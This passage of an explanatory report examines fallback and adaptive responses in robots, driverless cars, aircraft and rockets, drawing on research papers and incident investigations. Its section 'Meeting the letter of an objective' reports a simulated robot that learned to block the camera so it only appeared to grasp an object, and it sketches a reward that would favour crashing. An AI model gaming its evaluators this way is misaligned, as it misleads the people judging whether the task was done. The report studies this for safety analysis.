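An adaptive backup may correct its model of the road too late to prevent a crash. On a wet road, the car in the earlier example has to start braking about 40 metres from the wall. If the backup corrects its model only at 30 metres, the car still hits the wall at about 6.7 m/s. The car also measures its grip mainly by using it, so it may drive normally on a slippery road for some time before the monitor can detect a problem. An adaptive backup is therefore more useful for keeping a moving car under control than for stopping it when the remaining distance is already too short.

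### Searching for a new way to move

If a robot loses a leg, retuning its controller may not be enough, because its usual gait may no longer work with any controller settings. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that can find another gait by trial and error.

Most of the work happens before the robot is damaged. In a simulation of the intact robot, an algorithm generates millions of gaits and records the share of time each of the six feet spends on the ground. Dividing each share into five levels gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The algorithm stores the fastest gait it finds for each combination, which produced a map of about 13,000 gaits that use the legs in different ways.

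When the damaged robot slows down, it tests a gait that the map predicts will be fast and measures the actual speed, without trying to diagnose the fault. A statistical model then revises the predictions for similar gaits, changing the most similar ones most. The robot chooses its next gait by predicted speed plus a bonus for uncertainty, and stops searching once its best measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the highest remaining prediction.

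Suppose the map predicts that its best gait will reach 0.30 metres per second, but the gait reaches only 0.05 because it relies on a missing leg. The model lowers its predictions for other gaits that use that leg heavily. The robot then tries a gait that hardly uses the leg and reaches 0.22. If the best remaining prediction is 0.24, the robot stops searching, because 0.22 is more than 90 per cent of that prediction (0.216).

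Cully and colleagues damaged a legged robot in five ways, including removing legs and breaking one. It typically found a working gait in 66 seconds and ten trials, and most searches took between 24 and 134 seconds. The result is striking because nobody had given the robot a plan for any of these faults. They also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage.

However, the robot could fail safely because it was small, close to the ground and walking on an indoor floor, and it could stand still between trials without making anything worse. An aircraft could not spend a minute trying ways to fly that might fail, and a taxi could not experiment with steering in traffic. Even a 1 per cent risk of harm per trial adds up to nearly 10 per cent over ten trials. The search works best where the machine can already stop safely, so its main benefit is to let the machine finish its job.

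Later robots adapt while they walk. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a walking controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, varying friction, payload and motor strength. During training, the controller received a short code summarising these conditions. A real robot cannot measure this code directly, so a second network learned to estimate it from the robot's last half second of movements and commands. On a real Unitree A1, the second network updated its estimate about ten times a second.

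The A1 robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure in the researchers' trials, but succeeded in only 70 per cent of attempts to walk down steps on a hiking trail. Unlike the networks in NASA's F-15, the A1's networks did not change their weights in use. They had learned beforehand how to respond to a range of conditions, so how well they handle a new condition depends on whether it resembles that range.

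Training can include damage as well. In 2025, the robotics company Skild AI showed robots that kept moving with jammed motors or damaged limbs, using a network it had trained on many different simulated bodies. Such demonstrations suggest that a robot may no longer need to stop and search after losing part of a leg. They do not establish a failure rate, and the experimenters again chose the damage.

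### Letting a language model choose

A robot with no faults can still meet something strange, such as a traffic light on the back of a lorry. A language model may be able to work out what the object means but can take seconds to answer. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) split the task between a fast check and a slow one.

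The fast check is an out-of-distribution detector that compares a description of the scene with records of normal operation. If the scene looks unfamiliar, a larger language model starts reasoning about whether the robot should carry on or use a fallback. Meanwhile, the planner chooses movements that keep all of these options available. Every plan must share the same first few seconds, because the language model has not yet chosen an option, and each must remain physically possible afterwards.

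Suppose the taxi is travelling at 18 m/s, can brake at 6 m/s², and detects an odd object 60 metres ahead. The language model needs two seconds to respond. If the taxi keeps its speed, it will cover 36 metres in that time and need another 27 to stop, which is 3 metres more than it has. If it slows at just 0.5 m/s² while it waits, it can still stop in time. If the model took 4.2 seconds, the taxi would have to slow at about 2.4 m/s² and would be down to about 8 m/s when the response arrived.

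This design guarantees that the chosen fallback is still available, provided the language model answers within the time allowed and the planner's model of the robot is accurate. It cannot guarantee that the language model chooses well, and it does not help if the fast check misses a problem. Engineers specify the fallback regions, such as safe landing areas for a drone, so the system adapts mainly by choosing between them.

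A later design from the same research group does more of the reasoning before the alarm. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), the slow models identify fallback destinations and possible dangers while the robot is operating normally. When a monitor triggers the fallback, a faster planner finds a path to one of those destinations, avoiding places it classifies as unsafe. The researchers tested the design in simulation and on a real quadrotor, and used recorded data from a four-legged ANYmal robot to test how well it recognised unsafe places. The design reduces the delay, but only for dangers that the slow models anticipated in general terms.

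*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to choose between actions that a robot arm's own controller proposes. A separate learned model first predicts the outcome of each action, because vision-language models are poor at predicting outcomes from raw motor commands. This method can prevent a failed grasp, but the arm can usually pause while the software decides, so the experiments test timing less strictly than experiments with a moving car would.

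### AutoAgent0

*AutoAgent0* (2026), from researchers at UCLA and three other universities, applies a similar idea to existing driving models without retraining them. The driving model proposes several paths. A separate perception module looks for objects the model may have missed, and a rule-based checker scores each path for risks such as collisions and leaving the road. If any paths pass, the car follows the best of them.

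If no plan passes the checker, a vision-language model receives the camera images, the route and the reasons for rejection. It picks one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. Ordinary software then tries different distances and speeds for that manoeuvre, and the checker scores the results. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and can choose again. In the main tests, the car brakes if nothing has passed after three calls to the model.

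The researchers ran the system in Fail2Drive, a driving simulator benchmark with unusual hazards such as animals on the road. With a driving model called SparseDriveV2, and Claude Opus 5 choosing the recoveries, the share of successful routes rose from 63.4 to 83.4 per cent. Stronger driving models gained less: BridgeDrive, which already succeeded on 85 per cent of routes, reached 90.3 per cent. The researchers also added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2:

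| Protection around the driving model | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Checker, with braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| The same, with the extra perception | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Extra perception and random recovery manoeuvres | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Extra perception and recovery chosen by Opus 5 | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checker and fixed braking prevented most of the collisions. Adding the language model's recoveries gave 9.4 more successful routes per 100 than braking alone, but also 9.5 more collisions. *AutoAgent0* attributes this to the car moving past obstacles instead of stopping behind them. This trade-off may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would be a poor one for a taxi on a public road unless the collisions were very minor.

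The success rate also favours systems that keep moving, because a car that stops safely and runs out of time has failed its route. The driving model alone succeeded on 63.8 per cent of 160 routes, compared with 55.6 per cent when the researchers added a simple Responsibility-Sensitive Safety monitor. Their adaptation of the 2024 two-speed design succeeded on 48.8 per cent, or 61.3 per cent when they gave it AutoAgent0's manoeuvres. AutoAgent0 itself succeeded on 83.8 per cent. The gap shows that having manoeuvres other than stopping helps, but it is weak evidence against the original two-speed design, which its inventors had not built for this benchmark.

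The results also depended on the language model. With the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, success fell to 80.5 per cent and collisions rose to 0.210 per route, as many as with random manoeuvres. On one route where another vehicle blocked the way, Qwen switched between creeping and swerving, and repeatedly misjudged the vehicle's motion and which side was clear. The car hit something and ran out of time. Opus 5 reversed to make room and then drove round the vehicle. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle at first, but it braked and waited, which gave it time to correct the mistake. Overall, GPT-6 Astra matched Opus 5's success rate with slightly fewer collisions.

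AutoAgent0 keeps monitoring a recovery and can interrupt it, because checking a plan only before the car carries it out is not enough if the surroundings then change. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring in 1,000 simulated trials of a rule layer around a robot agent. The layer detected 61 per cent of the problems that developed during an action. Systems that only filtered commands in advance detected none of them, though they blocked forbidden actions just as well. The layer also reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100 to 22 per cent.

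AutoAgent0's final braking does not have to pass the checker, so the system would brake even if a lorry were close behind. An always-stop rule has the same weakness. The system avoided some collisions by stopping this way, particularly where there was little room to pass, because none of the 15 manoeuvres fitted.

These tests differ from a real road most in their timing, because the simulator paused whenever the car waited for a recovery decision. Opus 5 took a median of 4.2 seconds to decide, and in that time the taxi travelling at 18 m/s would cover 75 metres. If it braked at 6 m/s², it could stop in three seconds and 27 metres. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that a real car would need separate low-level safety control during the delay. In an emergency, the fixed response would therefore have to act first, and the language model could at best decide how the car should get moving again.

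## Where does unforeseen behaviour come from?

Experimenters chose most of the faults and hazards in the previous section, but accident investigations deal with ones that nobody planned. In most of the cases below, every part worked as its designers intended, and in three of them a safety response caused the damage.

### The right manoeuvre in the wrong situation

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. Two seconds after the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction. She crossed the taxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi, which then hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from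 an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps into the crossing. The taxi is moving at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the taxi's lane. The taxi has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
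| −0.25 s | The taxi's software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software identifies a side impact. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 s | It moves off to pull over. |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins, because her body is holding the taxi back. |
| By 5 s | Remote assistance staff connect to the taxi's video and sound. |
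| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a fault response, and the taxi begins to slow. |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest. |

The taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph while pulling over, which greatly worsened her injuries. Pulling over can be the safer choice after an ordinary sensor fault because it gets the car out of the way of traffic.

The software misclassified the collision because it relied on its record of nearby objects just before the impact. It had stopped tracking the woman reliably two seconds earlier, and the taxi's own body partly hid her from the lidars. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of inadequate design that ISO 21448 covers.

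The taxi did have one useful piece of information, since it had braked for an object in the road ahead and its software treated any such object as a possible person. It still began to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping.

The wheel-slip response then limited the harm, although it did not detect the woman. Her legs disturbed the motion of the wheels, and the software treated this as a problem with the vehicle. Without this response, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet.

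Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. In the Cruise accident, remote assistance staff connected within five seconds of the impact, so a pause of a little over three seconds would have let them see the scene before the taxi moved. They would have needed more time to interpret it and might still have got it wrong. Cruise first logged the accident as minor, based on a description from its remote assistance centre.

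Koopman suggests that Cruise may have favoured pulling over because of earlier complaints that its cars were blocking streets. He writes that "one can imagine" such pressure shaping the design, but offers no internal document showing that it did. The explanation is plausible because a company hears about blocked streets far more often than about trapped pedestrians.

The trigger should have changed the response, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose blocking a lane causes 10 units of harm, and moving with a person under the car causes 10,000. After a sensor fault, the chance that someone is under the car might be one in a million, so moving adds an expected harm of only 0.01. After a collision with an unidentified object, the chance might be one in ten, so moving adds an expected harm of 1,000, a hundred times the harm of staying put.

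Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and kept the rest of the fleet running. The exact sequence was unusual, and this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of Cruise's driving. But one injury in five million miles is consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate of nearly one per million miles. The rarity of a particular sequence is also a poor guide to the total risk from unusual events. If a thousand kinds of accident each happened once in a billion miles, one of them would happen every million miles on average.

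The dragging could have followed any other collision that left a person under the car without the software detecting it.

The taxi had also missed earlier chances to avoid her. It accelerated for the whole 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for collisions between other road users. The taxi still would not have hit her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane.

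### A safety function acting on bad data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. This threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, found that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

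The computers were responding to a stall that was not happening. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. The A330 had three units that supplied this angle, and one of them had begun producing brief false values, or spikes. The unit probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, and it marked the false values as valid.

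The flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three units to detect errors. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good result for 1.2 seconds. They rejected a unit only if the difference lasted more than one second. This method handled a sudden jump, a slow drift or a single spike.

It failed when one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present at the end of it. The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit. When the wait ended, they accepted the next values as valid without comparing them again. Airbus simulations reproduced the first dive with a spike of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and a true value of 2.3 degrees from unit 2, which gave an average of about 26 degrees.

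Two protective functions then acted together, one moving the elevators 4 degrees nose-down and the other adding 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and a second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values. Doing so here would have given about 2.3 degrees and removed the spike. Airbus had used an average for the angle of attack because of the airflow around the sensors' positions.

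A larger error would have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without one of the two protections if their result had exceeded 30 degrees. With unit 2 at 2.3 degrees, exceeding 30 degrees would have required a spike of more than 57.7 degrees.

Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992 while correcting another problem found in flight tests. Its engineers had considered two units failing together, but not one unit producing spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure either. The ATSB concluded that a systematic check of how the algorithm moved between its modes would probably have exposed the problem. It doubted that the automated safety analysis tools available in 2011 would have done so, because they mostly examined the effects of known failures.

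ATSB also considered how rare the event was. It was the only such dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Certification guidance allowed "hazardous" failures, the second most serious class, at rates up to 10⁻⁷ per hour. A rate estimated from one event is imprecise, and the 95 per cent upper limit is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, slightly above the allowed rate. Although the observed rate was within the guidance, ATSB considered the flaw very undesirable, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm.

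Engineers had limited what the protections could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the high reading had lasted two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. The other protection did not operate with the landing gear or flaps extended. The ATSB therefore thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft.

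### A backup with the same fault

Flight 72 still had two healthy units when the third failed. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had two units for measuring its position and motion. They had the same hardware and software, and one guided the rocket while the other ran as a backup. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both failed within a tenth of a second.

The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to code inherited from Ariane 4. This code aligned the units before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 4 needed this so that a late pause in the countdown would not force a long realignment. On Ariane 5, the code did nothing useful after lift-off.

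One of its steps converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven conversions that might overflow, but protected only four to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that the other three values could not become too large, which was true on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, and the specification for the units did not include its flight path.

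About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number overflowed. The software detected the error, reported the failure and shut the processor down, as specified. This fixed response is reasonable for a random hardware fault, because the backup unit can take over, but here the backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply into the airflow, began to break up and self-destructed.

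Both units were bound to reach the overflow at almost the same moment, so these failures were not independent. If each unit had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, both would fail on one flight in 100 million. The board recommended that such units keep sending their best estimates after an error. That would probably have saved the rocket on this flight, since the number that overflowed was no longer needed.

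### No fallback, or one that ends too soon

Waymo's incidents in 2026 mostly involved cars that carried on when they should have stopped. In April, one car detected floodwater, slowed and drove in. TTNews reported that this happened in San Antonio. NHTSA's description of the defect covers only faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, which could make slowing down look like a sensible compromise, even though it is a poor one when the water is too deep to cross at any speed.

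Closed freeway lanes have proved harder to deal with. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed off a lane. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software might fail to recognise the zone, give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In the second case, a car could enter a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

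Waymo stopped its freeway trips in May and began updating the software on 16 June. A recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, gives 25 June as the date the cars returned to freeways. On 29 July, Holt (2026) still described the return as gradual in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. That makes 24 since April, at least 15 of them on three days. One would expect such clusters when many cars run the same software and meet the same closure.

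The three cars on 9 November were probably the ones that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates that event to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week.

A day after the Burlingame incident, another Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car in a traffic break weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on, holding traffic back so crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it.

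A driver who has never seen a traffic break can usually guess what the officer wants. A monitor that checks only sensors, brakes and following distance may find nothing wrong, because the danger is further up the road, where people may be working in lanes they believe are empty.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. KQED reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then paused freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo has continued to test on freeways with specialists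 behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and on 30 November Rivers reported that the company was still working on a permanent fix. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

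In that case, the car's initial response was correct, but it did not stay stopped. Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the resulting recall had worked, because most of the known violations came after the software update. The Cruise taxi also stopped and then moved off too soon. These cases all depended on when a car should move again, which engineers tend to give less attention than what should make it stop.

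Waymo has called the freeway events "largely isolated incidents" and says that none of the closed-lane events in the latest recall caused a collision or injury. It also reports 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure may be accurate and still be a poor guide to safety in construction zones, which make up a small part of all driving. Eleven incidents without an injury are also weak evidence, because even if they were independent, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the chance of injury would be 24 per cent per incident. California's restriction seems reasonable on this evidence, especially since the problem had returned after one attempted fix.

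### Meeting the letter of an objective

A learned controller can also behave unexpectedly even when its sensors work and the situation is familiar. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, which may differ from what the designers wanted.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described how they trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using human judgements instead of a score written by engineers. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot practised what the network predicted they would prefer. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it.

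From that camera angle, a real grasp and a false one looked alike, so people approved of both, and the false one was presumably easier to learn. More practice with the original clips could have just made the robot better at the false grasp. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth, which solved this problem.

The same thing could happen to a learned fallback. Suppose engineers train a taxi in simulation and deduct 1 point for every second it blocks a lane and 50 points for a collision, which ends the run. If help takes two minutes to arrive, waiting loses 120 points and steering into a barrier straight away loses about 50, so training would favour the collision. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points would remove that incentive, but could produce a taxi that never risks moving to a clear shoulder.

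Engineers can catch an error this obvious by watching a few runs. An error is harder to notice when the rewarded behaviour is right in nearly every test and wrong only in a rare situation. For example, a car may be rewarded for pulling over, which is wrong when someone is under it.

### What would have prevented these cases

The table gives a judgement, made with hindsight, on three possible remedies.

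| Case | Better specification | Better monitoring | An adaptive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Yes, by requiring the taxi to stay put after hitting a possible person | Only if it could detect someone under the taxi | Unlikely while the software identified a side impact |
| Qantas 72 | Yes, by requiring the algorithm to handle repeated spikes | Yes | Only if it learned to distrust the faulty unit |
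| Ariane 501 | Yes, by including the new flight path or keeping the units running | No, because the software detected the error | Unlikely with both units shut down |
| Flooded road | Yes, by requiring a stop before deep water | No, because the car detected the water | Possibly |
| Closed lanes | Partly, by changing the order of priorities | Yes, where the car did not recognise the closure | Possibly |
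| Traffic break | Yes, but with side effects | Only if it could recognise what the police were doing | Probably the best candidate |
| Simulated robot hand | Yes, by rewarding a real grasp | Yes, with a second camera | No, because learning produced the behaviour |

Flight 72 was the clearest missed opportunity for monitoring. The faulty unit began producing spikes two minutes before the first dive. The computers dealt with almost every spike separately and kept no lasting count, so a unit could make many short errors without being rejected. With a running total like the one in a CUSUM test, the computers could have excluded the unit well before the dive.

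Adaptive responses would have helped least where the machine had the wrong information. A more capable planner with the same incorrect information, that the Cruise taxi had been hit from the side, might have found a better route to the kerb and dragged the pedestrian further. An adaptive response is more promising for the traffic break, because the car's sensors could detect the patrol car and the difficulty was interpreting its movements. Traffic was also moving slowly, so a language model might have had the few seconds it needs. A fixed rule against passing any police car with flashing lights would have worked too, but it could leave a taxi stuck behind one parked at the roadside.

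Specification does well in the table partly because anyone can write the missing rule after an accident. The ATSB says of flight 72 that engineers would realistically have required the algorithm to withstand repeated spikes only if they had already known about the problem. Rules written after an accident prevent it from recurring but may not prevent other kinds of accident.

Some rules need less foresight. The rule "After any collision, stay still until a person has looked" would have protected the pedestrian under the Cruise taxi even though nobody had imagined how she would get there, and it would cover many other unforeseen collisions. The drawback is that cars will sometimes block the road while they wait for help. The wait can be long if many cars need help at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco.

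## What happens when many vehicles fall back at once?

A taxi that waits two minutes at a junction for advice from a person delays only the few drivers behind it. If hundreds in one city do this at once, they can block ambulances and overwhelm the people who advise them. Testing a single vehicle cannot reveal these harms.

A small remote staff can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars requests help once every 100 minutes on average, independently of the others. Staff then receive about eight requests a minute and almost never more than 20. During a power cut, a flood or a holiday traffic jam, the requests are no longer independent because the same event affects many cars at once.

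### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

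This worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the company had not stopped sooner because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations rather than cancel trips immediately.

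The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company also reported in its filing 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a category the regulator defines as stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car drove on by itself. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

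Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate. Even so, 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each add up to at least 53 hours.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car completely blocked a street that a fire crew needed. A third was in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the surge cannot have caused that obstruction. Stationary Waymo cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

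Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the company was hardest to reach when the city most needed it to move cars. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

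SFMTA found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and thinks its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, a step that turns away new passengers but does not clear the cars already on the street.

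### Why a queue can grow suddenly

A small rise in the share of cars requesting help can overwhelm staff, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, each reaches one dark traffic signal a minute, and staff can clear 40 requests a minute. If 4 per cent of crossings prompt a request, staff receive 32 a minute and keep up. At 5 per cent they receive 40, which is their limit. Above 5 per cent, requests arrive faster than staff can answer them.

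If 8 per cent of moving cars make a request each minute, staff receive 64 requests in the first minute and clear 40, which leaves 24 cars waiting. The queue passes 160 cars after ten minutes and 270 after half an hour. It levels off at 300 because waiting cars make no new requests, and the 500 cars still moving make only 40 a minute, which staff can clear. At that rate, each stopped car waits about 7.5 minutes.

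| Crossings that prompt a request | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Nearly all | Few | Short |
| 6% | 667 | 133 | 3.3 minutes |
| 8% | 500 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10% | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |

The 5 per cent threshold depends on the size of the fleet. With 400 cars instead of 800, the same staff could cope with requests at up to 10 per cent of crossings. A company could therefore run a small fleet through several power cuts without a queue, add more cars with identical software, and have a serious jam in the next power cut. This is consistent with Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting them to its current scale.

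In the example, withdrawing slightly more than 300 cars would clear the queue and leave almost as many cars moving as before. Keeping those cars on the road would not move more passengers during the blackout, because for each one that moves, another has to wait.

The model leaves out some effects that would make the problem worse and one that would ease it. A stopped car can trap the cars behind it, and staff may need longer to interpret a crowded junction. But cars stuck in traffic also reach fewer signals, so they make fewer requests.

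### Waymo's fix and its critics

Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and lets them proceed "more decisively" at dark traffic signals. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director as saying that cars in a region-wide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at these junctions. The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests for remote assistance.

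This is an efficient way to shorten the queue. If it reduced requests from 8 per cent of crossings to 1 per cent, the 800 cars would make eight requests a minute instead of 64. The company would need 60 per cent more staff to handle 64.

The drawback is that no person checks the car's decision. How much this reduces safety depends on how often staff would have stopped a car from making a mistake. If that happened once in 10,000 crossings, a day with 7,000 crossings would have less than one such mistake on average, but at once in 100 it would have about 70. The fix also applies only to dark signals, so it would not help if a flood or a crowd prompted the requests.

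The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has proposed a floor for the minimal risk condition that would rule out many stops in live lanes, and he sees the blackout as an argument for it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car is arguably level 3 instead of level 4 if it waits for help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not. He also notes that he and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans covering overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and roads blocked by automated vehicles. Smith's view that such conditions are foreseeable is more convincing than Waymo's description of the blackout as a "novel challenge", particularly in a city that expects earthquakes.

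Smith suggests several possible causes, which he labels as speculation. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, or the cars might have rejected advice from staff. The company might also have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their software treats each car separately.

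Waymo later confirmed that there was a backlog, but not that poor sorting made it worse. The company has since told the city that it created a triage system for operational problems, which makes Smith's speculation about sorting more plausible. Triage could help even without more staff. If one car is blocking five others, answering its request first may free all six.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence that most cars behaved as designed, but the design contributed too. According to Waymo's filing, a car with an unanswered request waits until staff deal with it, which works only if staff are available.

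### Remote assistance as a third option

Unlike fixed and adaptive responses, remote assistance brings in a person who can look at the situation as it unfolds. This is valuable when the car's sensors work but the car cannot interpret what they detect, such as an officer's gestures.

The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that these workers advise its cars "but do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car. In an emergency, a firefighter may therefore have to leave other work to get in and move the car.

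Advice can also be wrong. Every company that answered questions from Senator Markey's office claimed its driving system would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. A car that accepts bad advice lets the person meant to correct its mistakes add a new one, but a car that rejects too much good advice stays where it is.

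Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one person for every 43 cars, which may be plenty when cars need help independently of one another. Waymo would need about 105 people on duty to keep the same ratio for the 4,488 vehicles it recalled in November. Even then, it would not have enough staff if a single event made most of the cars in a city need help at once.

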